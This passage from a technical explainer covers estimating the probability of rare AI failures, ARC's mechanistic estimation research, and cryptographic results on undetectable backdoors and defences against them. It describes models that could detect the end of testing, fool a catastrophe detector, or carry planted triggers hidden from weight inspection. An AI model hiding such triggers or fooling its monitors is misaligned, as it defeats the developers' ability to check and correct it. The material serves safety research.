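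In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the risk across a deployment can be high even when no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

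The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers adapted their prompts to the model. It also assumes that the riskiest prompts in a small sample already follow the pattern of the far tail. A shared trigger that appears in one prompt in a million would break that pattern, and the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

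Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their estimates of $Q(x)$, which count any answer the judge labels harmful instead of one fixed sentence. They used 30 per cent of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request will have had versions in both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests.

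### Training a model to lower the estimate

An estimate of a rare failure's probability could also serve as a training signal. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to reduce it.

Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is very close to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. The estimate depends on the failing inputs the search found, so lowering it means correcting the model on those inputs. This approach shares a known weakness of adversarial training, that protection against one search method often does little against another.

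Activation extrapolation would extend the idea to failures that nobody has an example of. In QLD, training could change the activations on ordinary inputs so that fewer of the synthetic combinations produce the target, even if no real input is known to produce it. ARC compares this to latent adversarial training, which searches for small changes to a model's activations that would cause a failure, rather than for inputs that would. Minimising an estimated probability therefore includes adversarial training as a special case, and this is ARC's main reason for working on activation extrapolation even though importance sampling performed better in the comparison.

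Wu and Hilton propose this use but don't test it. Training could make the estimate wrong instead of making the model safer. For example, QLD's estimate would fall if training made the two parts $a$ and $b$ line up only on the inputs that cause the failure, because the random combinations would then rarely reproduce the failure.

### Why a low estimate is not an upper bound

Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. But a single estimate can still be far too low, without any sign of the error.

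If the earlier model that fails on "red red red" also fails on "blue blue blue", and each word is "blue" with a probability of 3 per cent, the true failure probability is $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$. The altered distribution favours "red" and lowers the probability of "blue" to about 1.5 per cent, so a run of 1,000 samples has only a 0.35 per cent chance of containing the second failure. In nearly every run, the estimate is about $10^{-6}$ with an apparent error of 8 per cent, although the true value is 28 times higher. In the rare run that includes "blue blue blue", that one input has a weight of 7.8, and the estimate jumps to 0.008, nearly 300 times too high. The average over many runs is correct only because the rare overestimates offset the frequent underestimates.

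One safeguard is to draw half of the samples from the original distribution. If none of those 500 inputs reveals a new kind of failure, the $3/N$ rule gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the probability of undiscovered failures, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound is 6,000 times the estimate. Choosing a different $q$ cannot improve it unless we know something about where the other failures are, because making some inputs more likely makes others less likely. Importance sampling can therefore measure the probability of a known kind of failure very precisely, but we need knowledge of the model to put a tight bound on unknown kinds.

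The extrapolation methods can be wrong even with unlimited samples if the assumed curve doesn't continue into the tail.

Each of these figures also applies only to its own input distribution. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in use, including inputs that a deceptive model could use to detect that testing had ended. Under such a distribution, a single dangerous prompt of 20 tokens, the length used in the earlier examples, could have a probability as low as $10^{-100}$, but Wu and Hilton could check their methods only down to $10^{-9}$.

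## Deducing a network's behaviour from its weights instead of sampling

A mechanistic estimate deduces a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones. ARC hopes to use such estimates for failures too rare to sample and too well hidden for a search to find. So far its estimates have beaten sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights. ARC has no comparable result for trained networks, and on deep random networks the best methods still tend to rely on sampling.

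### The matching sampling principle

We can estimate a network's average output by running it on $N$ random inputs and taking the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, if it has a good enough explanation of the network's structure.

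Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$, where $c$ is a second input that ARC calls the context. Write $\varepsilon^2$ for $1/N$. The principle says that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ of at most proportional length, such that for every $\varepsilon$

$$\text{time of } G \;\leq\; O\!\left(\frac{\text{time of } M_\theta}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

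$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

and $G$ is mechanistic. The first condition gives the estimator about as much time as $N$ runs of the network, and the second holds it to the error of $N$ samples.

ARC added the context to close a loophole. Without it, the explanation could state the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. A context of 100 random bits allows about $10^{30}$ possible questions, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a particular context could encode an arbitrary program that no explanation written in advance could cover.

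The case for this conjecture rests on the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 for half of its inputs, but it does so for only 49 per cent. About 10,000 random tests would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that two parts of the circuit share an input, a fact that an explanation can include. For example, (A AND B) AND (B AND C) is true one time in eight, but treating the two brackets as independent gives one in sixteen.

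Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then specifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks every combination. If it could check only 512, it would assign each of the others a 50 per cent chance of giving 1. Its expected squared error would still be about a quarter of that from 512 random samples.

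Matching sampling's accuracy is a low standard for rare failures. If a failure's probability $p$ is below about $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, an estimator that always returned zero would meet the error condition, because its squared error $p^2$ is smaller than sampling's $p(1-p)/N$. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat it by a wide margin on highly structured networks, as in its example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events.

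### A working rule in place of a definition

The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Michael Winer of ARC gives the working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers a network's internal parts as well as its outputs. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not extrapolate that correlation to other inputs. It can still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't rely on them being representative.

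ARC illustrates the rule with a network that reads $n$ bits. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs it on 100 inputs, and every one returns 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return

$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

which is about 0.0001 for 20 bits. It counts the 100 outputs it has seen and keeps its original estimate of 0 for the others. If the network really does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may not return 1 until it has that explanation.

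This result is strange if an output of 1 means a failure, because the estimated failure rate stays tiny even after the network fails 100 tests out of 100. A developer would not ignore those tests, which show that the explanation is badly incomplete. The rule is meant to keep people from trusting a deceptive network just because it behaved well on the inputs they happened to test. It does not protect against an explanation that leaves out the reason for a failure.

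### Passing a distribution through a ReLU

ARC's method for random networks is cumulant propagation. A program summarizes the distribution of activations at one layer and uses that summary to calculate the summary at the next, without running inputs through the network.

The simplest case is a standard normal input $Z$ to a ReLU. The mean output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{z\,e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

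The mean square of the output is 0.5, half that of $Z$, so its variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$. Both figures come from calculation alone, whereas an estimate of the mean from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

Now let a linear layer add up four independent outputs of this kind, each with a weight of 0.5. The sum $Y$ has a mean $\mu$ of 0.798 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.341. These figures are exact, because means and variances follow simple rules under addition. The next step is a second ReLU. If we assume that $Y$ is normal, its mean output is

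$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \approx 0.821$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of falling below a given value. The true answer is 0.798, since $Y$ is a sum of numbers that are never negative, and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. The normal curve wrongly gives $Y$ some chance of being negative.

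The third cumulant $\kappa_3$ is the average of $(Y-\mu)^3$, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is zero for a normal distribution and about 0.163 for $Y$. Including it changes the estimate by

$$-\frac{\kappa_3}{6\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \approx -0.017$$

The new estimate is 0.804, which removes about three-quarters of the error. In a network this small, adding more terms doesn't always improve the estimate. Adding only the leading fourth-order term would raise it again, to 0.806.

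In a full network, the program also needs joint cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the neurons and the second-order ones are their covariances. Third-order cumulants describe how groups of three vary together beyond what the pairs account for, and so on. A linear layer with weights $W$ transforms them exactly:

$$\kappa(y_i,y_j,y_k) = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\;\kappa(h_a,h_b,h_c)$$

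where $h$ holds the activations before the layer and $y$ the values after it. The approximation happens at the ReLU, which the program writes as a series of polynomials called a Hermite expansion. It keeps the cumulants up to some order $K$ and drops most of the rest.

Higher cumulants can reveal weak mechanisms that act in the same direction. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak terms, a trigger on one input in a million raised the standard deviation of their sum by half a per cent. It also changed the sum's third cumulant from 0 to −1 and its fourth from nearly 0 to about 100. But the change in the third cumulant is spread over $10^{12}$ combinations of terms, each with a joint cumulant of magnitude about $10^{-12}$. A program that drops small numbers one at a time could therefore discard all the evidence of the trigger.

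### Results for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the method to MLPs with normally distributed inputs and random weights. The weights are independent normal variables with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, the number of neurons per layer. The paper proves two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

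| Method | Squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $\varepsilon^2$ | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Basic cumulant propagation | $\varepsilon^2$ | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Factorised version, for $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller | $\varepsilon^2$ | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |

The factorised version stores the largest tables of cumulants in a compressed form, which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. The dropped terms shrink as the network gets wider because the covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the program has to treat repeated neurons separately. When the researchers removed this and one other adjustment, the error stopped falling with width.

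The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover, and treated averages over about 17 billion samples as ground truth. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised methods were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient in most settings. With eight, they began to perform worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. A standard way of spreading samples more evenly improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

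These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The theorems limit the average error over random choices of weights, so at most one random network in 100 can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But weights set by training or by an attacker are selected for their effects, so the resulting networks may not resemble typical random ones, and the theorems give no guarantee for them.

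### Rare outputs in random networks

To test the method on rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and gave cumulant propagation of order 3 about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would take.

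With $N$ samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about $1/N$, which here is about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. It outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$.

By comparison, importance sampling on small trained transformers was typically off by a factor of five or more in Wu and Hilton's experiments. But the new test is easier, because the rare event is a large value of a quantity that is close to normally distributed, and nobody has hidden a trigger in the network. The 30 per cent figure also comes from averages over groups of networks with similar probabilities, so it doesn't limit the error for any single network.

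These estimates can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stopped being random as it learned. *Estimating the expected output* also cites Fischer and colleagues, who used a second-order version to train small image classifiers in 2022. The method can therefore run on trained weights, although its accuracy guarantee no longer applies.

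### Products of many random conditions

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers another kind of problem, in which many conditions must hold at once. In one example, $k$ random planes through the centre of a sphere each divide it in half, and the task is to estimate the chance that a random point lies on a chosen side of every plane. This is also the chance that all $k$ neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active.

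If the planes were all perpendicular, the answer would be $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million for 20 planes. Random planes aren't exactly perpendicular, so the estimator must account for how they overlap. It multiplies in one condition at a time, and after each step it simplifies the result, keeping the parts likely to matter most for the remaining conditions. ARC calls a method that alternates between exact calculation and simplification in this way a deduction–projection estimator. Cumulant propagation has the same form.

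Similar methods estimate how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. In these cases ARC roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It does less well on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to pick one entry from each row and column so that every chosen entry is 1. All these problems are random and fairly symmetric, and they contain nothing learned that an explanation could describe.

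### The difficulty with depth

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC also invited outside competitors to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a limit on computation. Competitors could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The warm-up round opened in May 2026 with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers.

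For the first prize round, the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The second round therefore uses wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, to make cumulant methods more competitive. This round closes on 17 October 2026.

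*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled with the help of language models, gathers measurements from the published entries. In one of them, third-order cumulant propagation was 46 times better than its comparison method at four layers but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at 32. The advantage shrank partly because small errors in the estimated means carry over from layer to layer and accumulate. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

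The census also reports two effects that resemble the problem of weak mechanisms. Neurons near their ReLU threshold tend to cross it together, and this tendency grows with depth. A method that treats the neurons as independent misses this. The errors of successive layers also partly cancel, so correcting only some of them can make the final estimate worse.

Cumulant estimates were still useful when combined with sampling. One team used them to predict part of the random variation in a sample and subtract it, which made its estimates about 2.4 times more efficient. The census covers only methods that people chose to publish, so it omits the top entries on the leaderboard.

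None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists. But random networks are meant to be the easy case, and the known mechanistic methods do not yet work on them at a depth of 32 layers. The prize for the best algorithmic idea will not show which approach is more accurate, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state a preference for mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

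### Building the explanation during training

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights.

A second version of the matching sampling principle makes this precise. A training program $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta = T(s)$, and an explaining program $E$ turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi = E(s)$. The seed fixes every random choice in training, so $E$ can follow how the weights develop. $E$ must run in time proportional to $T$'s running time, and the estimator must match sampling on average over seeds and contexts. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, but ARC would consider that well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

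The first version guarantees only that an explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. The explaining program also gets information from observing training that it may not be able to recover from the finished weights, because cryptographic methods could hide a network's structure.

However, the estimator has to use parts of the explanation without checking them. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining program can observe this selection, but there may be no short way to prove it from the weights. ARC accepts this limitation because checking such claims could multiply the estimator's running time by a factor proportional to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the estimator could take a billion times as long. Anyone relying on the estimate would have to trust the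 explaining program and the record of training.

ARC's most detailed attempt to deduce a trained network's behaviour from its weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail here because training can make high-order cumulants matter more than low-order ones. ARC instead writes the network as a polynomial in its inputs and stores the coefficients in the explanation. ARC believes a program could learn these coefficients while the network is being trained.

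The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of products of the coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough compared with the input, the estimator's time budget is large enough to approximate these sums by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC reported in 2025 that it had made substantial progress but had no complete solution yet.

One idea for deeper networks, again based on sophistication, is that methods for random networks might work on trained weights if those weights look typical of a suitable reference class. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. For example, if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the estimator may need a simple description of the scrambled values instead of the weights.

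### From an estimator to a safety claim

Even a good estimator for trained networks would be only one part of the plan. In June 2026, Winer listed five parts and described how far ARC had got with each:

| Part | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | They work for some random networks and other random problems |
| Finding structure during training | ARC's best guess is a form of compression, with no substantial example worked out |
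| Handling real-world inputs | A set of technical questions that ARC has spent little time on |
| A precise standard of good behaviour | The part Winer considers most neglected |
| Detecting good results with bad causes (optional) | Nobody has stated a precise mathematical conjecture |

ARC's basic scheme estimates how often a catastrophe detector attached to the model would raise an alarm. If the model can fool the detector, the alarm rate can be very low while the real risk is high. Training the model to lower the estimate could then also reward it for fooling the detector.

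ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why the detector normally labels outputs as safe, then flag any input where the detector gives that label for an unusual reason. For example, a camera might show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because somebody has tampered with the camera. Winer says he cannot yet spell out how such a method would work and, as far as he can tell, neither can anyone else at ARC.

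Nobody can deduce the distribution of real inputs from a model's weights, such as how often people ask for help with homework. Winer therefore proposes learning that distribution from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that training might have shaped the model to fool its testers, whereas the process that produces the inputs has not been optimised to do so, unless somebody has poisoned the data.

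That distinction is becoming less clear. People paste AI-written text into their prompts, models read web pages written by other models, and AI agents send one another messages. Sampling can still measure how common such inputs are, but these inputs are weaker evidence of what people want, which matters for defining good behaviour. Sampling can also miss a rare dangerous string, like the shared trigger in the earlier example, and a distribution fitted to the sample may then give that string far too low a probability.

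Mechanistic training could make models safer by teaching them to avoid failures that ordinary training never samples. ARC makes the stronger claim that good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deception during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input. So far, the evidence for the first claim comes only from random networks, and there is no evidence for the second. An efficient estimate of a training loss would also help make models more capable, even if no one used it to prevent rare failures.

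## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect

Someone can also deliberately make a network fail on rare inputs. An undetectable backdoor is a planted hidden behaviour whose presence no efficient test can detect, under a stated cryptographic assumption. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such backdoors exist. It also proved, but only for special kinds of network, that they stay undetectable when the inspector can read every weight. Where these proofs apply, they strictly limit what any method that studies only the finished network can guarantee.

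### What the inspector has to tell apart

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The classifier is accurate on applications the bank kept back for testing. But the company holds a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The altered applications almost never arise by chance, so the bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

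The formal definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, returns a network $h$. The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a network $\tilde h$ and a key, and anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector $I$ gives the two kinds of network almost the same verdicts:

$$\Big|\Pr_{h \sim \text{Train}}\big[I(h) = \text{clean}\big] - \Pr_{\tilde h \sim \text{Backdoor}}\big[I(\tilde h) = \text{clean}\big]\Big| \;\leq\; \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

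Here $n$ is a security parameter, like the length of an encryption key. An efficient inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The function $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. An efficient inspector can measure accuracy, so the backdoored network must be about as accurate as the honest one.

The strength of the claim depends on what the inspector can see. A backdoor is "black-box" undetectable if no efficient inspector can detect it by choosing inputs and observing the answers, and "white-box" undetectable if this remains true when the inspector also has the architecture and all the weights.

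### Hidden from queries

The first theorem uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this to make a classifier that gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker chooses the answer. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this classifier differs from the original. The theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

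An inspector who reads the weights may still detect the backdoor by noticing the signature check, even though no efficient search would find an input that passes it. Similarly, the network that computes a hash function defeats importance sampling but not someone who understands the mechanism.

Further training need not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

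### Hidden with the weights in hand

The second theorem is much stronger about the inspector and much narrower about the network. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights stay at their random starting values, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)\Big)$$

Each $\varphi_i(x)$ is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Because of this regularity, adding the key to an input flips the sign of every $\varphi_i$ at once. The sum over the $\varphi_i$ then changes sign, and so does the answer.

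An efficient inspector who could spot the regularity could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The backdoor stays hidden even if the inspector gets the training data and the random numbers. But the key is the difference between an input and its backdoored version, so anyone who sees one such pair can use the backdoor on any input.

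Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Their proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, which is roughly the problem of detecting a faint signal that affects only a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to more general networks by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

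Goldwasser and colleagues had remarked that this guarantee is too weak to ensure that simply obfuscating their signature construction hides a backdoor in the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The inspector then cannot distinguish obfuscated clean networks from obfuscated backdoored ones.

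| Networks covered | What the inspector may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer, Random Fourier Features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Any trained network that its developer then obfuscates | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

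Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models. The extension requires a way to hide a message inside ordinary text. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs for readable weights require a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean network should look like. A pre-trained model has no such standard because nobody can write down the distribution of its weights. In a deep network, the hidden signal would also have to persist through the later layers.

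*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that no algorithm, whatever its computing power, can detect certain backdoors, so breaking an encryption scheme would not expose them. Honestly trained networks must therefore nearly always have the same weakness, since a sufficiently powerful test for it could otherwise tell them apart from backdoored ones. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to exploit the weakness.

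### From cryptography to interpretability

These theorems support an argument about interpretability:

1. Some networks contain a planted backdoor.
2. No efficient inspector can separate them from clean networks of the same kind.
3. Therefore, no efficient method that reads only the finished weights can certify every clean network and reject every backdoored one.

The conclusion follows because a method that did both would be an inspector whose two probabilities differ by 1. The definition also rules out much weaker methods. If a method certifies 99 per cent of the clean networks in one of these classes, it must also certify about 99 per cent of the backdoored ones. A method that never certifies a backdoored network must therefore refuse nearly all the clean ones. A sound proof method cannot certify a false statement, so an efficient one given only the weights would almost never prove that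 a clean network in these classes is clean.

The first premise is true by construction, but "clean" needs a clear definition. If small changes to the input can already fool honestly trained networks, an inspector could rightly refuse to certify any network, backdoored or not. The argument is strongest when honestly trained networks don't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore imagine a training method that always returns perfectly robust classifiers. If the method had an undetectable backdoor, nobody could efficiently confirm that a particular classifier was robust, because a small change to any input might fool a backdoored classifier that looks identical.

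Perfect robustness is impossible even without a backdoor, because in $d$ dimensions most random inputs lie within a distance of about $\sqrt d$ of one that gets a different answer. But the backdoor for Random Fourier Features needs a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where the attacker can choose a small $\varepsilon$. When $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 4 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. So even a certificate that covered only small changes would be out of reach.

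The second premise rests on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it doesn't protect a backdoor in a network small enough to search exhaustively. And it doesn't cover an inspector who has evidence that only an honest trainer could supply, such as proof of where the random numbers came from.

Even where both premises hold, interpretability can still explain much of what a network does. In the Random Fourier Features example, a researcher could describe the hidden layer as a set of random features and predict the average accuracy correctly. The heuristic explanation would be that these features have no further structure, and no efficient search would find a reason to revise it. This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, since the key is a short explanation of the strange behaviour, but nobody without the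 key could find that explanation efficiently.

The largest gap is between these classes and the networks that companies deploy. The result about queries covers every classifier, but it doesn't limit an inspector who reads the weights. None of the table's three results about readable weights covers an unobfuscated deep network trained throughout by gradient descent. They leave open whether such a network could hide a backdoor from an inspector who has its weights, and whether training would produce one without an attacker. ARC concludes only that if somebody can obfuscate a model's weights, analysing them would be "hopeless in the worst case".

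### Hiding on purpose and lining up by accident

The backdoor in Random Fourier Features is designed to make many small contributions change together. The model's answer depends on a sum of weighted cosines, none of which decides it alone, and the key reverses them all at once. The shared trigger in the earlier example of 10,000 weak mechanisms had much the same effect, but the two cases call for different conclusions about inspection.

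An attacker chooses the weights so that finding the common cause is as hard as solving a cryptographic problem. Better interpretability tools don't help unless they can solve that problem. When the effects of weak mechanisms add up to a failure by accident, nobody has chosen the weights to defeat a search. A researcher may be able to find an earlier activation that many of the mechanisms depend on, or reach the failing input by lowering the margin step by step. Inspection can still miss the failure because it is rare or because the network is large, but the theorems give no reason to think that it must.

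The theorems also give no estimate of how often accidental failures happen. A company that trains a model itself, with trusted staff and trusted random numbers, may have good reason to rule out a planted backdoor, but it would know no more than before about whether the model's weak mechanisms line up on some untested input.

### A defender who sees the trigger

An inspector who has to judge a whole network in advance faces a harder task than a monitor that checks each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the monitor's task as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

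1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution $D$ and a function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

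The defender may read the function's full description. A class is defendable if the defender has a method that wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could pick it in advance could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images, and defence would be impossible.

With unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

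$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is now the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Defence works when $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/d$.

The winning method learns a replacement function from random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 per cent chance of including a changed answer, and the learner's error rate is at most 0.5 per cent. Most votes are therefore for the original answer, and Christiano and colleagues' proof implies that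 the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

This method can take exponential time, but if an efficient program can learn the class from examples, an efficient program can also defend it. The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function. One example is a class of random functions that each store the answer for one special input separately. No efficient program can learn such a function from examples, but a defender can read the function's description and check whether its input is the special one.

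If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect a backdoor in a Boolean circuit of moderate size noticeably better than by random guessing. This holds even though the defender has both the complete circuit and the trigger.

Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a defender can check how many bits the tree read.

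Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in $10^{12}$. If the trigger's paths through $f$ and $f^*$ contain $k$ and $k^*$ questions, the trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. So $k + k^*$ must be at least 40, and one of the paths must contain at least 20 questions. A random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1 per cent. The trigger was random when the attacker chose $f$, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in $f^*$. A defender who flags any input that takes at least 20 questions is therefore rarely wrong.

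Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computed its answer and doesn't run the function on any other input. A simple version, which flags an input when some gate receives a combination of values that is rare on random inputs, fails for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on exactly one of its $2^n$ inputs (about one in a trillion when $n = 40$) in which every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form makes the rare event visible, so a defence might have to reorganise the computation before examining it.

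The paper is also motivated by the possibility of a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, without any attacker. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the attacker's method in the game must work for a random trigger, whereas a trained model has no such restriction. It also gives a reason to distrust defences based on learning a replacement, which is that a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour in the first place. It suggests that training is unlikely to produce its cryptographic construction, but that a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

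### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program for modular addition gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, one can pick a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result soon makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong on $x + y$ itself.

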